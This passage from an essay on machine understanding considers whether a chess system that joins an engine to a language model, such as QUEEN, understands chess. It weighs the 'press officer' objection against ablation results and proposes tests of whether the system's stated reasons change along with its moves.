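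A pass is also easier to interpret because understanding comes in degrees. Khalifa holds that even a student who has learned a correct explanation by rote has some understanding, but could have much more. A system that passed the protocol would have shown that it can use chess ideas in several ways, with new positions and new people, which is good evidence of considerable understanding in the ordinary sense, within the range of positions and learners tested. King takes a similar view of science. He thinks a machine that taught people a principle it had discovered would provide important evidence of understanding, although a fluent explanation alone would not.

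### An engine joined to a language model

The system most likely to pass today would have at least two parts, an engine that finds the moves and a language model that talks about them. Someone may object that the engine can't explain anything and the language model plays much worse than the engine. On this view, neither part understands chess as a strong human player does, and connecting them creates nothing new.

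The premise is debatable, since current language models play better than most people. The inference is also weak, because a whole can have an ability that its parts lack. A grandmaster understands chess, for example, even though no single brain cell does.

A better version of the objection compares the system to a champion with a press officer. The champion chooses the moves, and the press officer gives journalists excellent reasons that the champion never considered. Each may understand something, but the two together don't seem to form a third thing that understands. Whether an engine and a language model are like this depends on how much they share.

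A language model that gets a move from Stockfish and then writes about it shares very little with the engine. The connection is much closer in QUEEN, where the outputs of successive layers of Leela's network feed into the language model as it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only this connection and some new symbols for squares and pieces, leaving both networks unchanged. The training used questions about the board, such as which pieces would attack a certain square after a series of moves.

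The researchers then tested an early version without each element. With both, its estimated rating was 1782. When they replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces, the rating fell to 514, the same estimate as for a model that lost all its games. It also fell to 514 when they kept Leela but skipped the training on questions. QUEEN's chess ability at that stage therefore depended both on Leela and on the language model having learned to read Leela's activity.

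*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) measured what a system loses when its parts communicate only in words. The researchers built two versions of a chess system that differed only in whether the chess program's output reached the language model as text or as internal numbers. The text version did worse, particularly on tasks with several steps, and training did not improve its commentary. The text evidently left out information that the language model could have used. But a closer connection may still lose something, and QUEEN still plays worse than Leela does alone.

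A defender of combined systems can also reject the demand that the reasons match the engine's calculations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make the answer sensible, not a report of the mechanism that produced it. People can't describe the activity of their brain cells either. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a language model to recite millions of Stockfish's positions, but it doesn't justify the press officer's explanations. If someone says they moved a knight because the bishop was unguarded, listeners assume they would have reconsidered had it been guarded.

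Researchers can test this connection in both directions. They can guard the bishop and see whether the move and the stated reason change together. They can also explain a mistake to the system in words and see whether it then plays better in similar positions, as a human Go player does after an explanation of the ring attack. A third test is to replace Ana's games with Ben's and see whether the lesson changes from spotting the checkmate to rechecking plans. If the system passes all three, the fact that engineers built it from two parts is little reason to deny that the whole understands something. If it keeps giving the same reasons whatever happens on the board, it is still only a strong player with a separate part that talks about its moves.
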